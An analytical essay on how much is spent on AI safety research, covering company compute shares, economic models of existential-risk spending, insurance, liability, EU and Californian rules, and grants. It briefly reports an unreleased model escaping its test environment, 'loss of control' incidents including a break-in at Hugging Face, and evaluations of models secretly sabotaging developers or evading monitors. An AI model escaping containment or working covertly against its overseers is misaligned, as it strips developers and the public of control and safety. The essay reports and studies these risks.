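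Within weeks, OpenAI seemed to change direction. It paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). New monitoring also increased the computing power OpenAI needed by about a fifth, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

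This 20% is for monitoring the systems that OpenAI already has, whereas the earlier promise was for the Superalignment team's research, which was supposed to look for ways to make future systems controllable. If monitoring takes 20 units of computing power for every 100 units of other work, it accounts for a sixth of the total, which would put OpenAI far above most estimates in this section. But a company could use that much computing power on monitoring without learning how to build a safer model.

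### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For research that AI led, the share was about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

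The company calls these figures conservative. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that work advancing safety and capability equally was counted as capability. If such work used another 10% of the computing power, counting half of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%.

One week is a small sample, though. A large training run could push safety's share down, and a round of safety tests before a release could push it up. Anthropic also did the sorting itself. It plans to have independent evaluators verify such measurements and to publish new figures regularly, which would deal with much of this problem.

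Measuring by computing power may also understate how much attention safety gets, because examining an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. The 6% therefore doesn't measure the share of Anthropic's researchers who work on safety.

If 6% of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use went to safety, that would be about $356 million in half a year, or about $710 million a year. This is more than all the charitable grants for AI safety in 2025, even without counting salaries. The true figure could easily be half or twice as much, because the calculation applies the share from one week in July to the previous six months, and part of the $5.93 billion paid for staff to use Claude for other purposes. Even half would be large compared with most funders' budgets. Counting only charitable funding could therefore miss more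 than half of AI safety spending.

### The ratios side by side

The grants in this table are charitable grants for AI safety.

| What the figure measures | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in all AI research | 2018–2023 | 2% |
| Papers at ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Papers at two conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Staff at four AI companies | March 2026 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's computing power for research and development | One week in July 2026 | 6% |
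| Grants as a percentage of four technology companies' capital spending | 2025 | 0.14% |
| Grants as a percentage of Anthropic's computing costs | 2026, estimated | 10% |

The last row divides the $1.8 billion that funders expected to give by twice what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year. The result is about 70 times the figure in the row above. Part of the difference comes from growth in grants, but most comes from dividing by one company's computing bill instead of the capital spending of four much larger companies. Both calculations are correct, but a campaigner could cite the row above to make safety look badly neglected, or the last row to make it look fairly well funded.

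One share can't be used as an estimate of another. In the same year, a company might have 3% of its staff working on safety, give them 6% of its computing power and get 15% of its papers from them. A change in a single measure is easier to interpret, if its definition stays the same. Silva's count is the best example here because it uses the same rules for all six years, and by those rules safety's share of papers grew about thirteenfold.

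## Is AI safety research underfunded?

Economists who calculate how much society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe usually arrive at sums far above current spending. The calculations depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much research can reduce that risk, and nobody knows either precisely. If the risk over the next decade is at least 5% and research can reduce it noticeably, AI safety research is probably substantially underfunded. If the risk is 1%, the case for more spending is much less clear than the best-known calculation suggests. Research on preventing catastrophes is probably also more neglected than research in general, but no one seems to have measured by how much.

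### What a small cut in risk is worth

American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people give up for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. A person who faces a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove that risk. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

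The sum falls in proportion when the risk is smaller or the money removes less of it:

| Risk of death | Share of the risk removed | Worth to each person | Per year, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | One tenth | $10,000 | $500 |
| 0.1% | One tenth | $1,000 | $50 |
| 0.01% | One tenth | $100 | $5 |

Because the same research protects everybody, even the last row comes to $34 billion for the 340 million people in the United States.

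Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they stayed home and businesses closed. He claims only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

### Jones's model

The table shows what safety is worth, but how much to spend on it also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for T years. After that, either the catastrophe happens or the person lives out a normal life. Spending on safety is optimal when another dollar for safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

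If society spends a share s of GDP every year, the remaining risk is

δ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets δ at 1%, φ and ξ at one half, and T at ten years. Spending 10% of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so it removes half of the removable risk, or a quarter of the total, and leaves a risk of 0.75%.

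The person in the baseline is selfish and places no value on future generations. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
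| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In the other third of the simulations, the best amount was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, assuming a risk of 0.1% or making the money a fifth as effective reduces the best amount to zero.

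### Counting ten years of costs

These recommendations look too high on Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing all the removable risk in the baseline would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, so it costs far more than the safety is worth. These numbers come from the March 2025 version of the model, which seems to compare the value of a life with one year of spending, even though the spending lasts for ten.

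Counting all ten years of costs changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten would. The right amount to spend each year is then 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. At the baseline risk of 1%, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so a selfish person should spend nothing, while someone who also cares about one future generation should spend about 5% of GDP.

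The case for heavy spending therefore depends on either a higher risk, more effective research or some concern for other people. Many AI researchers think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, although the questions were not specifically about the next ten years.

Jones also offers a shorter rule, in which the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals effectiveness × risk × the value of a life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and he takes 0.01 as a cautious figure. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so for a 1% risk the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. This should also be a total for the decade, or about 0.18% of GDP a year. For the United States that is roughly $56 billion, about 30 times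 what charities worldwide expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

The results of the rule and the full model differ so much because their assumptions differ about how much the first dollars achieve. With effectiveness fixed at 0.01, early spending achieves a great deal and later spending much less. In the full model, the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion.

Another $1 billion of research is worth the money to Americans if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 3.4 million. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the chance by only about one in nine million. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty about what a research programme can achieve, so a funder with good reason to believe in a particular project could easily be right to pay for it.

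### Other ways to value survival

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree with Jones that the case for more spending doesn't depend on the interests of people in the far future. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger sums. They imagine a planner who acts for all humanity and faces an AI that does every economically useful task better than people. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction immediately and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance of causing it 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to guarantee a safe and prosperous future. This assumes that doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their welfare. If the benefits of wealth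 level off faster, as most estimates suggest, the planner might refuse to build the AI. In the main example, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%, even though the AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year.

The two economists conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they put a price on removing the risk completely, which no research project can offer, and compare it with old estimates of spending, such as $50 million in 2020. Their calculation also relies on people's attitudes to saving, and they warn that it is unclear whether these describe how people feel about extinction.

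In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that governments will follow his calculation's recommendation. She looks at asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on learning to deflect them, halving a risk of about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at around $750,000 each. The corresponding figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because the survivors would be ten years older.

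Low spending on protection against asteroids might mean that people mind extinction less than the number of deaths would suggest, that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or that countries leave the cost to one another. Chevalier expects this last problem to be worse for AI, because a country can profit from developing AI quickly while others pay to make it safe. In a country of five million people, $1 billion of research would have to cut the risk by at least one in 50,000 to be worth the cost to its own citizens, even if the same research were well worth the cost to the world.

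### Adding some concern for strangers

A 2026 extension of Jones's model gives people some concern for lives abroad, which it estimates from what governments already spend on life-saving foreign aid. People in the model divide their income between consumption, aid and AI safety. Aid helps particular people, whereas lowering the risk of extinction helps all eight billion. The extension raises the best level of spending on AI safety from the shorter rule's 1.8% of GDP to 4%.

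For the United States, an increase of that size requires Americans to value an average foreigner's life at more than $500,000, or 5% to 6% of what they pay to protect their own. Aid budgets are weak evidence that they value foreign lives that highly. The post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that the most effective charities save a life for about $5,000. A government that valued each life at $500,000 would presumably fund those charities until opportunities that cheap ran out. Governments also give life-saving aid for diplomatic and commercial reasons.

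Aid from rich donor countries also fell by 23.1% in 2025, to 0.26% of their combined national income, according to preliminary OECD figures cited in *AllotNet* (2026). The extension bases its estimate on programmes that survived the cuts, which are likely to be the ones that governments care about most. Defenders of the estimate can reply that aid understates people's concern, since voters may doubt that the money reaches those who need it. The 1.8% starting point is a ten-year total, so the 4% would be about 0.4% a year.

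The $5,000 figure is also an objection to funding AI safety with charitable money, since a charity can save a life for far less than $10 million. The $10 million is what people will give up to protect themselves, while the $5,000 is what it costs to rescue someone else. A government deciding whether to reduce its citizens' consumption should use the $10 million figure, but a donor who cares equally about everyone should compare what each option achieves. With $1 billion, the charities would save about 200,000 people, so AI safety research would have to cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 40,000 to do better. This is about 85 times the reduction needed to justify the same spending to American taxpayers, though the comparison with charities leaves out future generations, whom many of these donors would count.

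### Comparison with other research

Firms invest too little in all kinds of research, so AI safety is especially neglected only if its developers keep an unusually small share of the benefits. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen estimated the usual share from three decades of data on American companies. They measured how much firms gain from research by others working on similar technologies, and how much they lose when rivals with similar products improve. Research returned about four times as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. According to an earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, the ratio had risen from three. In 2020, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compared the whole economy's growth with its research spending and found that, even on cautious assumptions, a dollar of research returned at least about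 $4 to society.

A typical firm keeps about a quarter of the value of its research. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI safety, but the share must vary widely between kinds of work. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing account balances may well keep more than a quarter of the value.

An AI company's owners receive a tiny share of the benefit from research that only lowers the chance of extinction. If the company is worth $2 trillion, a catastrophe that killed every American would cost its owners that amount. At $10 million each, the lives lost would be worth $3,400 trillion, so preventing the catastrophe would benefit society 1,700 times as much as it would benefit the owners. At Chevalier's lower value of $750,000 a life, the ratio is still about 130. The company's staff would also benefit from surviving, but even 10,000 people at $10 million each add only $100 billion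 to the private benefit.

This is good reason to think research on preventing catastrophes is more neglected than research in general, provided it does reduce the risk. Most AI safety research, including interpretability, lies between the two examples, and nobody can yet say how much each of its uses is worth. To measure the ratio properly, economists would need to know how much companies earn from their safety work and how much harm it prevents. They would also need to include harm to outsiders in the figures for capability research, because if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, society gains less from it than a ratio of four to one implies.

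### Whether more money would buy more safety

A common objection is that there are too few trained researchers to use more money. If the same thousand people share a budget twice as large, their salaries may rise without any increase in research. The number of people in AI safety grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the headcount described above. If charitable grants tripled in a year while the field kept growing at that pace, the money per person would more than double.

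Some safety funding could pay for computing power instead of salaries. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that moves chips from serving customers to safety research, mostly at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress. In the model, customers lose about two months' worth of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Those reductions would be well worth the lost service, but the model assumes that computing power produces safety knowledge, which people who worry about a shortage of researchers might dispute.

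Companies can also move existing employees into safety work, as Anthropic did late in 2026, far faster than universities can train new researchers. There is no obvious shortage of research to do, either. In one version of *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical research for importance and for how likely more work was to succeed, and several areas scored well on both. The think tank IAPS, in its version of the survey, recommends direct government funding and, separately, a stronger supply of trained researchers. None of this shows how much money the field could spend well in a year. Answering that would require tracking how research output changes when budgets rise sharply.

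Waiting for the field to grow has drawbacks too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that donors should probably spend more now. It models a donor whose grants build up a stock of research and influence over time. Earlier writers had suggested giving away just over 1% of the available money each year, but in the model, this could do up to 40% worse than the best schedule.

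A second objection is that safety research can speed up capabilities, as RLHF did. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post about AI strategy, argues that funders have to consider how companies will respond. If a donor pays $60 million for a fix that a company would otherwise have bought, the company can spend its own $60 million on a stronger model. The donation then adds no safety and pays for capability research. The post says that this applies much less to work on extinction risk that has little commercial use, so the objection is mainly a reason to choose projects carefully. Gan's results also support this. A laboratory can commit a fixed share of its computing power to safety before knowing how well the research will work, and it gives up little by doing so unless the research also advances capabilities.

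Others think that the field spends its money on the wrong work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field's history through its main events, finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical work rose to about 60% and became concentrated among a few organisations, above all Anthropic. This shift may be healthy, since researchers now have powerful models to experiment on. The gap between what specialists recommend and what researchers publish is more worrying. Specialists in *Expert Survey* favoured tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents, but hardly any of the papers in Silva's count were about tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies' own testing narrows this gap. Still, moving existing money between topics might reduce risk more than adding money and dividing it as it is divided now.

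### Doubts about catastrophe, and rising budgets

Much of the case for large budgets disappears if a catastrophe is very unlikely. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones and others for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. It examines what reasons such an AI would have to help or harm them. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand can accept everything else in Jones's model and still conclude that society should spend nothing.

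That conclusion is too strong if the first few projects are much more productive than later ones, a possibility the full model excludes. It also leaves out smaller harms. Research that makes an AI agent less likely to attack a stranger's computer is useful whether or not AI could cause extinction. The funding it deserves depends on ordinary losses that courts and insurers know how to value. Sceptics about catastrophe can therefore think AI safety is underfunded, though they would probably spend the extra money on different projects.

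Budgets are also rising quickly, with charitable grants expected to more than triple in 2026, which weakens arguments based on figures from 2020 or 2022. But whether the current level is right depends far more on the size of the risk than on the difference between last year's budget and this year's. In the corrected version of Jones's model, the recommended spending at a 5% risk is more than $2.5 trillion a year for the United States alone, and no plausible growth in grants would come near that. At a 1% risk, with the same assumptions about effectiveness, today's budgets are already too large.

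### What people say in surveys

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, about 70% said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Jones took his estimates of risk from this survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey's questions reflected the interests of funders who campaign on extinction risk. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers share the concern about extinction.

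Researchers put less emphasis on extinction when they describe their worries in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, based on thousands of written answers sorted by hand, found that most concerns were more immediate and more varied. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can want more safety research for reasons unrelated to extinction. But they don't show which research the 70% had in mind.

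Experts in other fields are uneasy too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security specialists surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would accept to stay ahead in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

Respondents to these surveys did not have to say what they would give up to pay for the research, and the example of asteroid defence suggests that this omission matters. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA should not do it at all. NASA's 2025 budget for asteroid defence was about $300 million, less than a dollar per American.

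## What could bring money to the AI safety work that the market leaves out?

Governments have begun to require tests of the most advanced AI models, so companies now pay for some safety work that no customer asked for. Public and charitable grants support some of the research that nobody could sell. Insurers still avoid AI catastrophes, and rewards for solving a safety problem have mostly been small. Each remedy suits a different gap in the market:

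| Why the work lacks money | Remedy | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers suffer the harm | Liability and compulsory insurance | Lawsuits under way; compulsory insurance only a proposal |
| Outsiders can't tell whether a model is safe | Compulsory tests and audits | In force in the European Union; mostly voluntary in the United States |
| Others benefit from research without paying for it | Grants | Several public programmes, and larger sums from charities |
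| Funders don't know who could solve a problem | Prizes and purchase commitments | A few prizes; apparently no purchase commitment |
| Companies fear falling behind careless rivals | Joint agreements and changes to company structure | A voluntary US accord that doesn't limit speed |

### Liability and insurance

If a company has to compensate third parties it harms, it has a financial reason to protect them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the break-in at Hugging Face. If the state wins, other developers will have some idea of how much such failures can cost them. But lawsuits take years, and they start only after something has gone wrong.

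Insurance could make companies pay for risks earlier, because insurers charge in advance. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

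Insurers can pay for safety research, inspect their customers, and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Their record is mixed. American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving became 30% safer. But some cyber insurers have reduced claims by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information, which makes the public less safe. Pollution insurance seems to prevent disasters such as oil spills, but sometimes seems to increase small, frequent pollution.

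Trout argues that an insurer can learn from small claims as they arrive, but a single disaster could ruin it, so it has to study the causes of disasters beforehand. Nuclear power is the best example. American Nuclear Insurers employs its own engineers, inspects power stations and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the owners of American nuclear power stations set up an institute to inspect their plants. They also set up a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) that covers only members of the institute. Sceptics can reply that Three Mile Island was already insured when the accident happened.

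Insurers sell cover for small and medium-sized failures of AI products, which companies already have commercial reasons to prevent. But ordinary business policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so hardly anyone has cover for an AI catastrophe.

A law could require such cover, but Trout expects a badly designed one to achieve little. If it made many companies carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would exclude the worst cases and wait for claims on the rest. The largest AI companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Trout prefers a law that bans captives and makes a few leading developers each buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. They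 would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk.

### Shared research and very large losses

Competing insurers have the same problem with research as competing AI companies. Suppose a $50 million project would reduce the expected claims against each of five developers by $15 million. If each developer has a different insurer, each insurer would save only $15 million, so none would pay for the project. A single insurer covering all five would save $75 million, so it would fund the project. Trout therefore wants a single insurer, preferably a mutual, and cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly spend more on prevention.

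An insurance monopoly creates a different danger if companies are liable only when they are negligent. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer could keep claims down by keeping everyone's standards low. It would then have little reason to fund research that raised them. Strict liability removes this incentive because a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Even then, no insurer would pay for a completely new way to build AI that had nothing to do with its customers' products. Safety by design, one of the topics that companies neglect most, would still need grants.

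Insurance also covers very little of a very large loss. Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which is 2% of a trillion-dollar disaster. A $2 billion policy would cover 0.2%, and the insurer would lose no more if the damage were ten times as great. When Trout wrote in 2025, a $20 billion bill might have bankrupted OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic now takes in almost that much in a quarter, so insurance would add little to what victims could recover from the company.

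Trout had already concluded that the extra money was not the main benefit. AI founders tend to be optimistic and are racing each other, while an insurer would employ people to look for catastrophes. Precautions against a $2 billion disaster might also prevent a much worse one. That is plausible for hacking by AI agents, where small and large failures have similar causes, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to seize control, because an insurer would get no warning from smaller accidents.

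Nobody can buy commercial insurance against human extinction. For losses too large for insurers, Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government charge AI companies a premium based on risk and spend some of the money on safety. This would in effect tax risk, and someone would have to set the rate. For a trillion-dollar disaster, the annual premium would be $100 million if the yearly chance were one in 10,000, but $10 billion if it were one in 100. Insurers have priced some rare disasters reasonably well once they thought of them, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures during Covid-19. Trout doubts that governments or markets were any better prepared.

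### Laws that create customers for testing

A law that requires safety testing creates customers for it without anyone having to put a price on the danger. The European Union has gone furthest with such laws. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to test them and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks and loss of control. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines.

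The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that sold as much all year as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion. If such a company saved $100 million by skipping tests and had a 10% chance of receiving the full fine, the fine would cost it $200 million on average. At a 2% chance, skipping the tests would be profitable. How much testing the law leads companies to fund therefore depends heavily on enforcement.

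A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the final version kept independent external evaluation as a requirement, after discussions about removing it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is sensible for the company, but it weakens demand for evaluation where skills are scarcest, because the requirement doesn't make anyone pay to develop tests for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

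*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The AI Act still applies to companies that do not sign.

The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office sent formal questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Such questions are an early step that can lead to an evaluation by the Office itself. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

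### California's rules

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a yearly plan for preventing catastrophes and to report on new models before releasing them. They must also tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own plan, which is far below the European maximum. Because each company writes its own plan, the law also gives it a reason not to promise too much.

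In September 2026 California adopted SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. An auditor can't check its own earlier work or have a business interest that would bias it. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The incentive to hire one is indirect, since an audit can help a company limit its liability. Auditors must register from 2029, and Governor Gavin Newsom has brought some of the other deadlines forward by about a year.

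Newsom also asked experts to advise within two months on stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals, which include placing independent verifiers inside the leading companies and requiring an emergency shutdown switch that outsiders check regularly. Either proposal, if adopted, would create steady work for evaluators.

A new Californian law directly creates customers for safety work. SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. But the law protects the chatbots' own users, whose parents might have paid for some protection anyway. No similar requirement protects potential victims of a biological attack.

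### The American accord and its auditors

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies promised controls on their models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of it. Donald Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method either. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

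The White House announced deadlines on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

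OpenAI had already signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the accord.

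Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such arrangements. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the conflict of interest, but someone else would have to supply the funds.

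Access for outside evaluators can be as hard to settle as payment. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, a company can spend a great deal on outside checks and learn little from them.

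### Whether the rules pay for research

Most of these duties pay for people to check whether existing safeguards work, which is useful but different from inventing better ones. A rule that lets AI companies comply by passing a standard set of tests would probably make the tests cheaper to pass without making models safer, as the 1979 sulphur rule made scrubbers cheaper but no more effective.

The European rules could go further, because they require companies to deal with dangers such as loss of control without prescribing a technique. If no existing technique is good enough, a company would have to pay for research or keep its model off the market. But if the AI Office accepts whatever the best companies currently do, the law will bring slower companies up to that level and do little for new research. The AI Office's first decisions will show which standard it applies.

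Evaluation can also lead to discoveries, so funding for it overlaps with funding for invention. Goodfire will publish what it learns from watching OpenAI's models train, and if an evaluator finds that a monitor misses half of a model's sabotage attempts, researchers have a problem to work on.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that is at least $200 million a year on average. A rough estimate puts the computing power its safety work already uses at $710 million a year, so the promise may not increase the company's spending unless it covers something new.

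### Grants for work with no buyer

Research that everyone can use but nobody can sell needs push funding. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is one of the larger public sources of it. In February 2026 the project had more than £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

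The grants cover subjects such as game theory, cryptography and the theory of what computers can solve efficiently. A company with a model to release next month has little reason to study these. But on the rough estimate above, £27 million would cover only about two and a half weeks of the computing power that Anthropic's safety work uses. A fund this small can't pay for experiments on the scale of a large AI company's, but it can still be valuable if it pays for different work.

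ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has a narrower focus. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, and on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that may help in writing specifications. Such a proof is useful only if the specification covers the behaviour that matters. Engineers can state exactly what a power grid controller must never do, but "do not manipulate people" is much harder to express in mathematics. Both British programmes fund basic research, so it will probably take years to learn whether AI companies use the results.

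In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Part of the money came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, so public and charitable funding overlap more than they appear to.

Grants can also help an organisation grow. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. The organisation planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually. The group is now larger, but a better test of what the money achieved will be whether FAR.AI meets its own targets of making three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 and influencing companies' safety standards.

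Trout cites two proposals for tax incentives for AI safety or security. A tax break could support research in a company's own laboratory, where outside researchers can't work freely. But it would reward whatever the company managed to label as safety, and the counts of papers and staff show how broad that label can be.

### Safety money that comes from AI

Much of the money for independent safety research comes from people and companies that profit from AI. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says it has no influence on which projects receive grants. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the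 project, chooses them through its existing process.

Charities have similar connections. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made most of their fortune from Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. FAR.AI says that its variety of funders protects its independence. Two of its five principal funders are these charities. The others are Schmidt Sciences, which a former head of Google co-founded; a fund that the AI industry supports; and a research centre at Georgetown University that began with a large grant from Coefficient Giving.

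These ties don't show that any donor has distorted research. Early investors in AI companies may have understood the risks sooner than most people, and some gave money to AI safety long before it was popular. The conflict of interest is greatest for work that could reduce the companies' value, such as campaigns for strict limits on AI. If a foundation has a $100 billion stake in an AI company, a 1% fall in the stake's value loses it $1 billion, which is four times what the OpenAI Foundation expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

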